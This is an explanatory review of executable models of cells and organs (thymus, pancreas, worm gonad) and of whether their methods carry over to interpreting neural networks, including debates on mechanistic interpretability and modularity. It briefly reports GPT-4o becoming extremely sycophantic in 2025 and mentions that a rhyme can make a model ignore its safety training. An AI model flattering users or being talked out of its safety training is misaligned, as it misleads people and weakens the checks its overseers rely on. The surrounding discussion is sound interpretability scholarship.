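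A closer test came a year after the model, when Svensson Frej, Marsal and colleagues (2008) grew early thymocytes in pieces of fetal thymus for *Involvement of CCR9 at multiple stages of adult T lymphopoiesis*. Cells without CCR9 did as well as normal cells when each kind was grown alone, but produced fewer offspring when the two kinds shared the same tissue. They also did worse than normal cells when the researchers injected both kinds directly into the thymus of living mice. This supports the idea that competition reveals a weakness that can't be seen in an ordinary knockout.

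The simulation doesn't show that crowding rescues the cells. Wurbel and colleagues had a simpler explanation for the healthy knockout mice, that every thymocyte in them has the same handicap, so none has a stronger rival. Both explanations could be true. Svensson Frej and colleagues also found that CCR9 helps progenitor cells to enter the thymus, and that thymocytes without it are less able to attach to epithelial cells. In the simulation, the only disadvantage of lacking CCR9 was that cells could not follow CCL25.

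### Competition and the ratio of T cells

Efroni and colleagues noticed on the screen that thymocytes were piling up around the epithelial cells and that some died while they waited for a place. Nobody had programmed the thymocytes to compete. The competition arose from two rules in the program, that epithelial cells have limited room and that thymocytes die if they go too long without contact. The papers that supplied the data did not describe this competition.

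To test the effect of competition, the researchers changed how long the contacts last so that thymocytes no longer had to wait. In the normal simulation, most thymocytes died in the cortex, as most real ones do. Without competition, most survived that stage and died later in the medulla, the inner part of the thymus. This implies that waiting for epithelial cells helps determine where thymocytes die. The simulations also suggested that fast-moving cells are more likely to survive, though only up to a point, because some slower cells escape a later round of selection.

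Wurbel and colleagues had already designed their transplants to make thymocytes compete for limited places in the thymus, and said so. Efroni and colleagues therefore overstated how new the idea was when they wrote that competition among thymocytes had not been a subject of "experimentation or even discussion". The simulation added a way to switch competition off and see what changed.

The researchers then used competition to explain the well-known finding that about two CD4 T cells mature for every CD8 T cell. Most mature T cells are one of these two types. CD4 cells help other immune cells, while CD8 cells kill infected ones, and both develop from thymocytes that carry the CD4 and CD8 proteins together. Existing theories were about how a single thymocyte becomes one type or the other. In one theory, contact with an epithelial cell determines the type, while in the other, the type is random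 and the thymocyte dies if it is unsuitable.

Efroni and colleagues proposed that the ratio comes from queues instead. CD4 and CD8 cells attach to different sites on epithelial cells, so cells of each type compete only with each other. If CD8 cells stay attached longer, fewer of them can use each site, and more die waiting.

As a rough estimate, suppose that there are equal numbers of both kinds of site and that every site is always occupied. The number of cells a site handles per hour then equals its dissociation rate, the rate at which cells detach from it. For twice as many CD4 cells to get through, CD8 cells would have to detach half as fast as CD4 cells.

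The simulation produced a similar result, but the paper gives two ranges for it. According to the text, the 2:1 ratio appears when CD8 cells dissociate 1.7 to 3.3 times more slowly than CD4 cells. A figure caption gives a much narrower range within that one, with CD8 cells dissociating at 0.38 to 0.45 of the CD4 rate, or 2.2 to 2.6 times more slowly.

The researchers knew the ratio in advance and varied a rate until the model produced it, so the match is weak evidence for their explanation. But the difference in dissociation rates is a testable prediction. Efroni and colleagues acknowledged that their suggestions about competition still needed experiments.

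### The pancreas

The thymus model starts with an existing organ, whereas *Four-dimensional realistic modeling of pancreatic organogenesis* (Setty, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) simulates an organ as it forms. A mouse's pancreas begins around the eighth day of embryonic development as a patch in a flat sheet of cells on the gut. The patch swells into a bud, which grows into a lobed structure that resembles a cauliflower.

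The program described in *Executable Modeling of Morphogenesis* (Setty, Cohen and Harel, 2012) starts with about 500 identical cells and typically ends with around 10,000 objects. Every cell has a membrane, whose receptors are either bound or unbound, and a nucleus, whose genes are either expressed or unexpressed. A three-dimensional grid around the cells holds the positions of the neighbouring tissues and the concentrations of the signals they release.

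The first decision a cell makes is whether to become pancreatic, which depends on two signals from the notochord, a rod of tissue that lies above the gut. The program handles the decision in steps:

1. The cell's membrane keeps checking the concentrations of both signals. When each passes a threshold, the receptor for it changes from unbound to bound.
2. Once both receptors are bound, the gene *SHH* switches off.
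3. This causes the gene *Ptc* to switch on, and further events lead to the expression of *Pdx1*, the gene that marks pancreatic cells.
4. The cell changes from "endoderm" to "pancreas progenitor", and its sphere on the screen turns from red to green.

Meanwhile, other parts of the cell's statechart make it move and divide. As the simulation ran, the flat sheet became a bud, then a mushroom shape, and finally a lobed structure similar to the real organ.

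A few simulated cells never became pancreatic, although the modellers hadn't programmed any exceptions. They collected in clusters at the top of the bud and made up an average of 4% of the cells at about day 10. Real mouse embryos have similar clusters, which biologists can't fully explain. Setty and colleagues estimated from microscope images that these make up about 6% of the bud. This is one of the better results because it is quantitative and the modellers didn't set out to produce it. But biologists already knew about the clusters, and a similar percentage doesn't show that the real ones form in the same way.

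The researchers next removed some of the neighbouring tissues. Without the notochord, the simulated cells formed a small bud but never became pancreatic. Without the aorta, they did become pancreatic, but the tissue stayed flat. Biologists had seen similar results in earlier experiments when they removed the same tissues. The first result was partly built in, because in the program a cell cannot become pancreatic without the notochord's signals. It was harder to foresee that the cells would still gather into a bud.

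In another test, the researchers shuffled the connections between genes but kept the network's general characteristics. The cells multiplied at first but stayed unspecified, and the tissue remained flat. So cell division in a space of the right shape is not enough to produce the lobed shape. The researchers describe only one shuffled design, which they call an extreme case, so the test can't show that the original connections are the only ones that work.

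### The blood-vessel prediction

The pancreas model's best-known prediction is that the layout of blood vessels affects the organ's shape. *In-silico models of stem cell and developmental systems* (Setty, 2014), a review of the organ models, explains that the team suspected this effect and ran the model with different layouts. A reduced network of vessels led to a massive, lobed pancreas, and an enhanced network led to a highly branched one.

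Three years after the model, biologists published mouse experiments with similar results. Mice with fewer blood vessels developed a massive pancreas, and mice with more vessels developed a distinctly branched one. Setty considers the hypothesis validated, and the fact that the prediction came before the results supports this.

This comparison calls for some caution. Setty compares shapes in pictures, not measurements. Setty also reports that the mouse study found that blood vessels restrain branching, which is hard to reconcile with the pancreas being more branched in mice with more vessels. By 2014 the mouse study's first author was preparing a paper on the pancreas model with Setty, so the two projects were not entirely separate.

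Later research indicates that blood vessels can promote the growth of the pancreas as well as restrain it, depending on the signal and the stage of development. The review *Endothelial-derived angiocrine factors as instructors of embryonic development* describes EGFL7, a protein released by the cells that line blood vessels. When researchers made those cells produce extra EGFL7 in mice, the early pancreatic buds looked larger, but the pancreas later had fewer insulin-producing cells. The general prediction that vessels influence the growth and form of the pancreas has held up better than any simple rule about the effect of adding vessels.

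Setty admits that the organ models are qualitative. They often contain a few orders of magnitude fewer cells than the real organ, and the modeled genes can only be on or off. In the 2008 paper, Setty and colleagues claimed only "general agreement" between their simulated mutations and animal data.

A more recent paper, *Deconstructing the principles of ductal network formation in the pancreas*, points out that researchers have concentrated on the outer shape of branching organs, whereas experiments suggest that branching may be driven from inside, as small cavities open and join into tubes. Setty and colleagues, too, judged their model mainly by its outer shape. Modellers still use the broader approach, in which every cell follows its own rules, and call it agent-based modelling. A review of that field, *Agent-based modeling of morphogenetic systems*, presents the pancreas model as an excellent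 example of how modellers might work out which conditions an organ needs to form.

### Neurons and tumours

Setty and other colleagues used the same approach for neurons in the developing brain of rodents. New neurons travel towards the surface of the brain, partly by following the long fibres of other cells. The model reproduced the main phases of this journey and the abnormal patterns that appear when either of two genes is less active.

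The model also behaved unexpectedly when the researchers reduced the activity of one of those genes, *Lis1*. Many neurons repeatedly attached to a fibre and let go of it. Setty attributed this to conflicting instructions, one to follow the fibre and another to leave it. Checking this would require tracking individual neurons in a developing brain, which Setty believed was not yet feasible in 2014. Setty found no published evidence for or against it.

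Two later models represent a tumour much as the earlier ones represented an organ. *An Interactive Tool for Animating Biology* describes a statechart for each type of object in and around the tumour, including the cells that line blood vessels. The program creates many copies of each, as the earlier models did with their cells. *The tumor as an organ* also uses statecharts. The approach therefore carried over to disease, but reusing it does not test its predictions.

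### The worm's gonad

The work on the gonad of *C. elegans* comes closest to a full cycle of modelling, prediction and experiment. The gonad has two U-shaped arms, each with a distal tip cell at its far end. The tip cell displays a signal, LAG-2, which activates a receptor called GLP-1 on nearby germ cells. GLP-1 belongs to the Notch family, like the lateral receptor in the vulva. Germ cells with an active receptor keep dividing. As they multiply, they push older cells away from the tip, and those that get too far away enter meiosis, the type of cell division that leads to sperm and eggs.

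Setty, Dalfó and colleagues (2012), in *A model of stem cell population dynamics*, modelled the worm gonad on a flat grid. An appendix, *Model Documentation* (2012), lists the model's assumptions. A germ cell detects the signal if it is within three cell diameters of the tip, and its receptor then stays active until the cell is 11 diameters away in a larva or 16 in an adult. The modellers did not know what moves a cell from one early stage of meiosis to the next, so they made this happen at a fixed distance from the tip. The gonad's outline follows 32 snapshots based on measurements of live worms, so the organ's shape was an input to this model, whereas it was the main result of the pancreas model.

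Modellers can choose a program's assumptions to fit the facts, as they did with the rate of cell division in the worm gonad. Biologists knew that germ cells divide more slowly in adult worms than in larvae, but not exactly how much more slowly. The modellers made adult cells attempt to divide one fifth as often because values like this produced the right pattern of development. They described the factor of five as a qualitative change, not an exact ratio.

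The gonad model reproduced several known mutants. When the researchers made GLP-1 permanently active, dividing cells filled the gonad, as they do in worms with tumours. When they removed GLP-1's activity, the few existing cells all entered meiosis. Both results follow fairly directly from the model's rules, so they are useful for checking the program but test the biology only weakly.

When the modellers weakened the signal instead of removing it, one arm of the gonad kept its dividing cells in some simulations while the other lost all of them, although both arms follow the same rules. Setty suggests that an arm needs a minimum number of dividing cells at a certain time, or its population dies out. When both arms are close to that minimum, a chance difference between them can therefore lead to opposite outcomes. *Modeling stem cell population dynamics* (2011), a summary the modellers wrote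 for The Node, a website for developmental biologists, adds that when the signal reaches only the nearest cells, small differences in its range make the system unstable.

Worms with a certain mutation in *lag-2* show the same "all-or-none" pattern. In the 2014 review, Setty describes this as a later experimental finding that matched an unforeseen result of the model. But the original paper's abstract lists all-or-none patterns among the laboratory observations for which the model provided "unexpected possible explanations", so it is safer to count this case as a new explanation of a pattern that biologists may already have seen.

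In the simulations, the rate at which germ cells divide in the larva affected the pattern in the adult. Setty and colleagues then confirmed this prediction in experiments on worms, where early defects in cell division influenced whether the worm could maintain its dividing cells later. This is a better test than the permanently active receptor, because the effect appears long after its cause and no rule in the program links the two directly.

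Worm germ cells normally divide symmetrically, producing two cells of the same kind, and in at least 30 simulations this maintained the supply of dividing cells. The researchers also simulated divisions that each produced one dividing cell and one that started to differentiate. When adult germ cells divided this way, the worm gradually lost its supply of dividing cells. When larval cells did, the supply never became large enough, and a later change back to symmetrical division couldn't correct this.

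### Adding physical forces

In *Mechano-logical model of C. elegans germ line suggests feedback on the cell cycle*, Atwell, Qin and colleagues (2015) kept the statechart for each cell's decisions but replaced the grid with a simulation of physical forces. Jane Hubbard and Hillel Kugler worked on both this model and the earlier one.

| | 2012 model | 2015 model |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Squares on a flat grid | Spheres in three dimensions that push each other apart |
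| Shape of the gonad | Follows 32 snapshots | Follows the path of the tip cell, plus stretching |
| Movement of adult cells away from the tip | Favoured by a rule | Results from pressure between cells |
| Limit on division in adults | A cell needs a free square beside it | A cell pauses if squeezed below 70% of its normal volume |

As the third row shows, whether a behaviour is emergent depends on the model. In the 2012 model, the modellers had to program adult cells to move away from the tip. In the 2015 model, the cells changed direction without being programmed to, once the tip cell had stopped moving. The 2015 explanation is better because it needs one fewer assumption.

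The new model also exposed two gaps, the first in the growth of the gonad. Atwell and colleagues measured larvae and found that the part of each arm nearest the middle of the worm doubles in length late in development. When they modeled all the growth as movement of the tip cell, the cell had to travel so fast that it left the germ cells behind. They therefore added stretching to the model. They speculated that pressure from the germ cells causes the stretching, but did not test this.

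The second gap was in the number of dividing cells. Atwell and colleagues first tried to keep it stable by balancing cell division against cell death, but it always grew out of control, even with the slowest rate of division in the literature. Raising the death rate disrupted egg production before it solved the problem. The most reliable remedy was contact inhibition, in which cells stop dividing while they are being squeezed. The 2012 model had not needed this hypothesis because its grid already limited crowding by preventing cells from dividing without a free square beside them.

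From this, the researchers predicted that squeezed germ cells in real worms would divide more slowly. They tested this in worms with a mutation in *ced-3* that keeps surplus egg-forming cells from dying. They expected these cells to accumulate at the bend of the gonad and compress the dividing cells behind them. On the first day of adulthood, about the same proportion of cells was dividing in mutant and normal worms. By the second day, the nuclei in the mutants were closer together and a smaller proportion of the cells was dividing.

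The result matches the model's prediction and comes from an experiment that the researchers designed to test it, with 21 to 33 gonad arms in each group. The finding is still a correlation, since something else about the mutants could have slowed their cells, and Atwell and colleagues call for further tests. They also acknowledge that worms with an overactive GLP-1 receptor develop tumours, an apparent counterexample because the cells in a tumour are presumably crowded too.

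In the same year, *Emergent Stem Cell Homeostasis in the C. elegans Germline Is Revealed by Hybrid Modeling* (Hall, Piterman and colleagues, 2015) also combined an executable model with physical forces, though only for the adult gonad. According to Atwell and colleagues, this model too became stable only when pressure slowed cell division. The agreement is encouraging, but models of this kind often assume such slowing, known as contact inhibition, so both teams may have chosen it because it was familiar.

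Neither model produced a gonad in which all the germ cells descend from a single ancestor. In the simulations by Atwell and colleagues, several family lines still remained when the worm had used up its own sperm. This shared prediction was still untested in 2015, because biologists had no way to follow germ cells and their descendants in living worms.

Atwell and colleagues could not rule out that other settings would fit the data better, because simulating 100 hours of a worm's life took 10 to 12 hours on one processor core, too long to search the possible settings systematically. A later study, *Modeling the C. elegans germline stem cell genetic network using automated reasoning*, models the network of genes that controls the cells instead of the cells' movement. It credits the grid model with representing how cell division, differentiation and movement interact, and the 2015 model with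 overcoming the grid model's spatial limitations. Gonad researchers have therefore replaced the grid but mostly still describe a cell's decisions as discrete states and rules.

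## Three views on whether the method carries over to neural networks

Hardly anyone has said outright whether executable modeling will work on a trained network, because people who build executable models of cells write about cells, and most people who argue about interpretability never mention such models. But there are strong arguments about whether networks are the kind of thing the method could work on. Some researchers think that networks, like cells, have a design that people can work out. Others think networks are too complex to explain through mechanisms. A third group would copy the way biologists run experiments, or describe networks more coarsely, without expecting to produce a complete running model.

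### The case for carrying it over

The first premise comes from Fisher, Harel and Henzinger, who write that a fighter jet and a fruit fly have much in common, and that ideas from engineering the jet can help reverse-engineer the fly, even though the fly is in a way far more complex. Both are reactive systems with many parts running at once.

A neural network is less like a reactive system than a fly is. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so nothing inside it corresponds to the race between two signals in the worm's vulva. An assistant that keeps receiving messages and search results is more like a reactive system, but most interpretability research is about the network inside it.

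The argument also needs a second premise, that a system nobody designed can still have a structure people understand. The biologist Uri Alon defends this premise for cells in his textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. *Book Review* (2019), a review of the textbook by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, begins with the opposite opinion, held by a biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit on a computer by imitating mutation and selection. The biologist asked an electrical engineer what the circuit did, and the engineer refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist thought the same was true of organisms, and that people can take them apart and simulate them but have no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

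Alon replies that evolution tinkers at random but keeps arriving at the same few circuit designs. The simplest evidence comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, in which proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, including the genes for other transcription factors. Alon analyses a map of this network with 424 nodes and 519 connections, 40 of which are self-loops, meaning they lead back to the node they came from. If the connections were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of being a self-loop, so one would expect about 1.2 of them (519/424).

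Another common pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X controls gene Y, and X and Y both control gene Z. The real network contains 42 of these loops, while a random network of the same size would contain about 1.7. The loop has eight versions, depending on which connections activate and which repress, and two of them make up 80% of the total.

Alon also works out what the patterns do. If Z switches on only when X and Y are both active, and Y takes time to build up, the loop filters out brief signals to X. A brief signal ends before Y is ready, so Z stays off, whereas a long signal switches Z on.

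Alon's other evidence concerns reliability. Cells have to recognise the right molecules even though wrong ones also attach to them. Some cells use energy on an extra step that seems only to cause a delay. Wrong molecules fall off sooner than right ones, so if 1% of the attached molecules are wrong before the delay, the share is far lower after it. Researchers have also searched by brute force for chemical systems that could lay out a body plan reliably. Only a few small regions of the search space worked, and the systems in all of them used a similar mechanism.

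Wentworth concludes that the need to work robustly forces evolution to use a handful of understandable structures. Evidence from the worm's vulva roughly fits this conclusion. Ping and Tang searched every network layout that could produce the vulval pattern and found only three strategies, though this doesn't show which one the worm uses.

Wentworth once argued that there was no reason to expect understandable structure in organisms or deep neural networks, and Alon's book was a major reason for giving up that position. But the review contains no evidence about networks. Applying its conclusion to them depends on an analogy between training and evolution. If only a few designs work well, training should find them repeatedly too.

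Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, offers some support in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), but calls the analogies speculative. Olah reports that recurring patterns also appear in networks that process images, and that a few match ones biologists know from gene networks. Recognising one common pattern can make some circuits as much as 50 times simpler. But researchers can't simply repeat Alon's count, because the standard ways of finding such patterns assume that most parts are not connected to each other, and most neurons in neighbouring layers of a neural network are connected.

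The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook come closest to saying outright that biology's methods carry over. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), they argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems as they would study organisms. They complain that most tools for explaining AI answer one narrow question, such as which features counted most in a single decision, and that the answers don't add up to an account of the whole system. Biologists coordinate their work better. They break a behaviour into smaller functions, look for the part that performs each, manipulate those parts to test their guesses, and then try to rebuild the system from what they have learned.

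Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of neurons that detects curves in an image classifier. Olah and colleagues traced how these neurons get their input, ruled out rival explanations of what they respond to, and summarised more than 50,000 parameters in a few sentences. One of the team then built a replacement for the neurons by setting its weights by hand, and it responded much as the originals did. This last step is the closest to executable biology, because the explanation can be run and so shown to be wrong. Still, Kästner and Crook recommend biology's research strategy, not its modelling languages.

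They also give an example of what such work can achieve. CLIP, an image model, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, but researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

A critic might answer that biologists don't fully understand organisms either, least of all brains. Kästner and Crook reply that networks should be easier to understand, because researchers have full access to them and can choose to build models that are convenient to study. Potts (2025) agrees in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so "AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists".

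A deterministic system is not necessarily understandable, though. A pseudorandom number generator is a deterministic program designed to produce output in which nobody can find a pattern. Wentworth accepts that some programs are opaque in this way but thinks that biological circuits are visibly different from them. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks are different too.

### The case against

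One objection to Alon's argument is that a textbook contains only the circuits people have managed to understand. If biologists have explained the easy circuits and left the rest, the book shows little about how understandable cells are in general. The map of the bacterial network may have the same bias, because loops and tangled connections are harder to detect than simple ones.

Wentworth replies that some systems will remain unexplained until biologists have explained them all, so a system isn't opaque just because they don't understand it yet. Failure is evidence of opacity only to the extent that capable people have tried hard. Wentworth had also called many systems in several fields hopelessly opaque, and had usually been wrong. As Wentworth admits, these are general reasons for optimism. They don't explain why evolved circuits in particular should be understandable.

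The objection is good, but it doesn't undo all of Alon's evidence. Alon counted every self-loop on the map rather than choosing attractive examples, and a bias in detection would have to be very large to turn 1.2 into 40. But the count shows only that the network isn't random. People may understand what three genes do together without understanding what 424 do. The same bias affects research on neural networks, where the curve detectors are famous partly because someone succeeded in explaining them. A success rate over everything researchers tried is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts.

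Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and reject the whole project of explaining networks by their mechanisms. They classify AI models as complex systems, along with the weather, organisms and minds. Such systems have huge numbers of components with many weak connections, and behave in ways that a few components alone would not. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up what individual neurons do. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp. People often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

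They also argue that an explanation short enough to keep in mind will leave things out. Such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, while the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, about a billion times more. If so short a description were enough, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model in the first place. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with those cases, and they are often the dangerous ones.

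Their last argument is that the field has a poor record. One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network, but its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded most strongly to other kinds when researchers tried a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns from a decade of such work to be "roughly nonexistent" and would give the field fewer resources.

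Potts disputes this and lists cases where studying a network's internals led to better models, but concedes much of the argument when it comes to safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) respond to the argument from complexity by noting that biologists look for mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these levels is more mechanistic than the others. A neuron's firing can be a step in one explanation and the thing to be explained in another. So the weather example is a reason not to start with the smallest parts, but not a reason to give up on mechanisms.

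Executable biology supports this reply. Its models treat whole cells as units, and rules about those cells can still produce emergent behaviour, such as the competition among simulated thymocytes.

Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend something similar, called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them to change traits such as honesty. Because this involves studying and intervening on a model's internals, it would probably count as mechanistic interpretability under the definition by Barez and colleagues. So part of the disagreement is only about which level to study.

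The argument from size is harder to dismiss. Kästner and Crook point out that patterns recur inside a network, so there is less to explain than the number of parameters suggests, and that a useful description doesn't have to cover every parameter. One person also doesn't have to keep the whole explanation in mind. Programmers routinely work with programs far longer than a kilobyte by reading them a piece at a time and running them to see what happens. But an explanation of a network can be handled this way only if it divides into pieces that make sense separately.

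Unusual cases remain a serious problem. Kam and colleagues' model of the vulva failed mostly on mutants with a partly working pathway, which it could not represent. A simplified program of a neural network could miss dangerous exceptions for the same reason. Researchers can run such a program alongside the original network and look for differences, which they can't do with a prose explanation, but they still have to think of inputs that would reveal those differences.

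### Borrowing the discipline or the coarser levels

Someone who doubts that a complete model is possible can still learn from how biologists draw conclusions. Hu and colleagues explicitly propose this, taking their lessons mainly from neuroscience. They want researchers to distinguish between claims that are easy to confuse, such as the claim that a system contains some information and the claim that it uses that information. For example, activity in many areas of the human visual system reveals what category of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise it.

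They also separate causal relevance from causal role. If removing a component changes a network's behaviour, the component is relevant, but several accounts of its role may fit the result. Researchers should therefore say what operation they think it performs, and predict which other quantities should change and which should stay the same.

An experiment on mice went further and tested how the parts depend on each other. Before a mouse moves, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might produce this activity alone, both might keep a copy, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Together, these results suggest that either half can maintain the plan for the movement and restore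 it in the other, which silencing one half alone would not have shown.

Hu and colleagues treat even the choice of parts as a hypothesis. A researcher may look for single neurons, features or circuits and find something interesting, even though the behaviour depends on a different level. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct level. They think the best way to divide a model may depend on whether one wants to control it, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Researchers often split a model's activations into features with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, and the number of features depends on the settings they choose. Many regard this as a defect because they assume that a true list of features exists. If Williams and colleagues are right, no single running model would serve every purpose.

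Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard, close to that of executable biology. They want explanations to be "runnable", meaning detailed enough to turn into a working program. The program should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. But they acknowledge that success depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, an unproved conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise. They also warn that a good low-level explanation may not lead to a high-level one. They note that physicists don't generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics.

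Other researchers would start with the high-level description. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts a "biological" approach with a "physical" one. The biological approach divides models into features and circuits. It has helped engineers find bugs and adjust a model's personality, but it produces millions of features, which can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. The physical approach would look for a few quantities that summarise the whole model, as temperature and pressure summarise the motion of molecules in a gas. The essayist hopes for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models, but accepts that it might not be directly useful to engineers.

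One reader objected that such quantities would miss what matters most for safety. If a one-sentence rhyme can make a model ignore its safety training, the reader argued, a number that averages over millions of parameters will not reveal it. The essayist replied that the second law of thermodynamics was only an example of a guiding principle, like knowing that perpetual motion is impossible. The essayist added that features and circuits are still worth studying.

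*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the same comparison, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology and "learning mechanics", a proposed mathematical theory of training, as the physics. The theory would deliberately leave out most details, because a theory that included them all would be as complex as what it describes. It could not explain on its own what a network's internal states mean, so each field would depend on the other.

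An executable model of the vulva simplifies what happens inside each cell but keeps the cells separate, so one cell with the wrong fate stays visible. The objection to averages therefore applies less strongly to such a model. To build one for a neural network, however, researchers would have to find units that correspond to cells.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and there is some evidence on each.

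1. Do trained networks have parts? Anyone who hopes to read a network piece by piece needs it to have modularity, with many connections inside each part and few between them. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect countless weak connections instead. Researchers have begun to measure which description is closer.

2. Is removing parts informative? Kästner and Crook count on systematic manipulation to reveal what each part does. Hu and colleagues think it can, but only if the experiment separates rival explanations. Two neuroscientists have tried the method on a microprocessor, a system whose workings engineers already know.

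3. Can people rewrite a network as a program? The hand-built curve detector suggests that they can for a small piece. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about compression, a readable program for anything much larger will lose the unusual cases.

4. Does matching behaviour show that the mechanism is the same? Two programs can give identical answers by different methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for a match at every step, which is much harder to establish than a match in the answers.

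5. Does any of this scale? Kästner and Crook hope that findings about one network will transfer to others, so that each new model takes less work than the last. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that methods developed on small networks will work on the largest ones. Biologists have a similar problem in going from six cells to a whole worm.

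## Do trained networks divide into parts as organisms do?

A statechart assigns behaviour to separate objects, which in the 2005 model of the worm's vulva are cells. The modellers could draw one chart and run six copies of it because a cell has a boundary and affects its neighbours through only a few signals. The chart is also divided into parts that mostly follow their own rules, which kept it short.

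Organisms have parts of many sizes that are suitable units for an executable model. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes vertebrates as a hierarchy of organ systems, organs, tissues, cells and proteins, with specialised functions at every level. A trained network has layers and neurons, but a layer contributes to almost everything the network does, and a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anyone writing an executable model of a network therefore has to find out whether it contains other units that each do one job and interact little with the rest.

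### Measuring modularity

The usual measure of modularity is a score called *Q*, which comes from network science. To calculate it, one divides the nodes of a network into groups and compares the number of connections inside each group with the number expected by chance. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, give the formula as

*Q* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [ *l<sub>i</sub>*/*L* − (*d<sub>i</sub>*/2*L*)<sup>2</sup> ]

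Here *L* is the number of connections in the whole network, *l<sub>i</sub>* is the number inside group *i*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of connection ends at its nodes. The network has 2*L* ends, so random rewiring would put an end in group *i* with probability *d<sub>i</sub>*/2*L*, and both ends of a connection there with roughly the square of that probability.

Take two triangles of nodes, with one connection joining them. There are seven connections, three of them inside each triangle. Each triangle has seven connection ends, six from its own sides and one from the link to the other triangle. So

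*Q* = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)<sup>2</sup>] ≈ 0.36

Now take six nodes that all connect to one another, and split them into two groups of three. There are 15 connections, again with three inside each group, and each group has 15 ends. So

*Q* = 2 × [3/15 − (15/30)<sup>2</sup>] = −0.1

The negative score means the groups have fewer internal connections than expected by chance. Putting all six nodes in one group gives a score of 0, the highest possible for this network.

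A program searches for the division with the highest *Q*. The search can find accidental clusters even in a random network, so a score means little until researchers compare it with the scores of randomised networks. *Q* also measures only wiring, so two connections between a pair of modules lower the score even if they always cancel each other out and neither module affects the other.

### Goals that change one piece at a time

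Biologists can't watch modularity evolve over millions of years, so they simulate it. A typical program keeps a population of small networks, scores each one on a task, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. The resulting networks often work well, but they tend to have everything connected to everything else. Evolution produced separate organs such as hearts and livers, so the simulations seem to lack something that makes living things modular.

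Kashtan and Alon proposed in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) that what they lack is a changing goal. An animal's circumstances usually don't change all at once. If the climate turns colder, the animal needs a new way to keep warm but can go on digesting and moving as before. Kashtan and Alon called such changes modularly varying goals, meaning that each new goal combines the same sub-problems in a different way. An animal or network with a separate part for each sub-problem can adapt by changing one part. Without that separation, any change is likely to disturb everything else.

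One of their tests used an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns in each half counted as an object. When the goal was always "left and right", meaning that the network should answer yes only if both halves contained an object, the program evolved tangled networks. In other runs the goal switched every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right". These networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, and only that final part had to change when the goal switched.

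Kashtan and Alon got similar results with logic circuits, which also evolved faster under varying goals than under a fixed one. They suggested that switching goals guides the population towards a region where good solutions to both goals lie close together. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later worked out the effect mathematically for a simple case in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009).

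Some evidence from real organisms supports this. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) cite research finding that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. But they caution that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this piecemeal way, or whether those environments change quickly enough to matter.

### A replication that failed

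If modular goals reliably produced modular networks, that would help interpretability, because language models and robots also face many tasks that share sub-problems. In 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme open to newcomers, set out to test the idea with John Wentworth as mentor. They planned to reproduce the retina experiment and then move on to modern image networks.

They did not get beyond the retina task. Their program evolved tangled networks whether the goal was fixed or alternating, and no modules appeared when they tried different mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents.

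The team said only that the replication had "mostly" failed, because they had not copied the original exactly. They used simpler strategies than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduce, and they had not attempted the logic-gate experiment. They argued, however, that an effect general enough to explain modularity across biology should not depend on such details.

Their explanation was that switching between the same two goals may select for networks that are good at that particular switch. Many different networks can solve "left and right" perfectly. In a few non-modular ones, changing a handful of weights may happen to produce a perfect solution for "left or right", with even fewer changes than a modular network would need. Thousands of generations of the same switch would favour those networks, although they would be no better than other non-modular networks at adapting to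 a third goal. Changes in nature seldom repeat so exactly.

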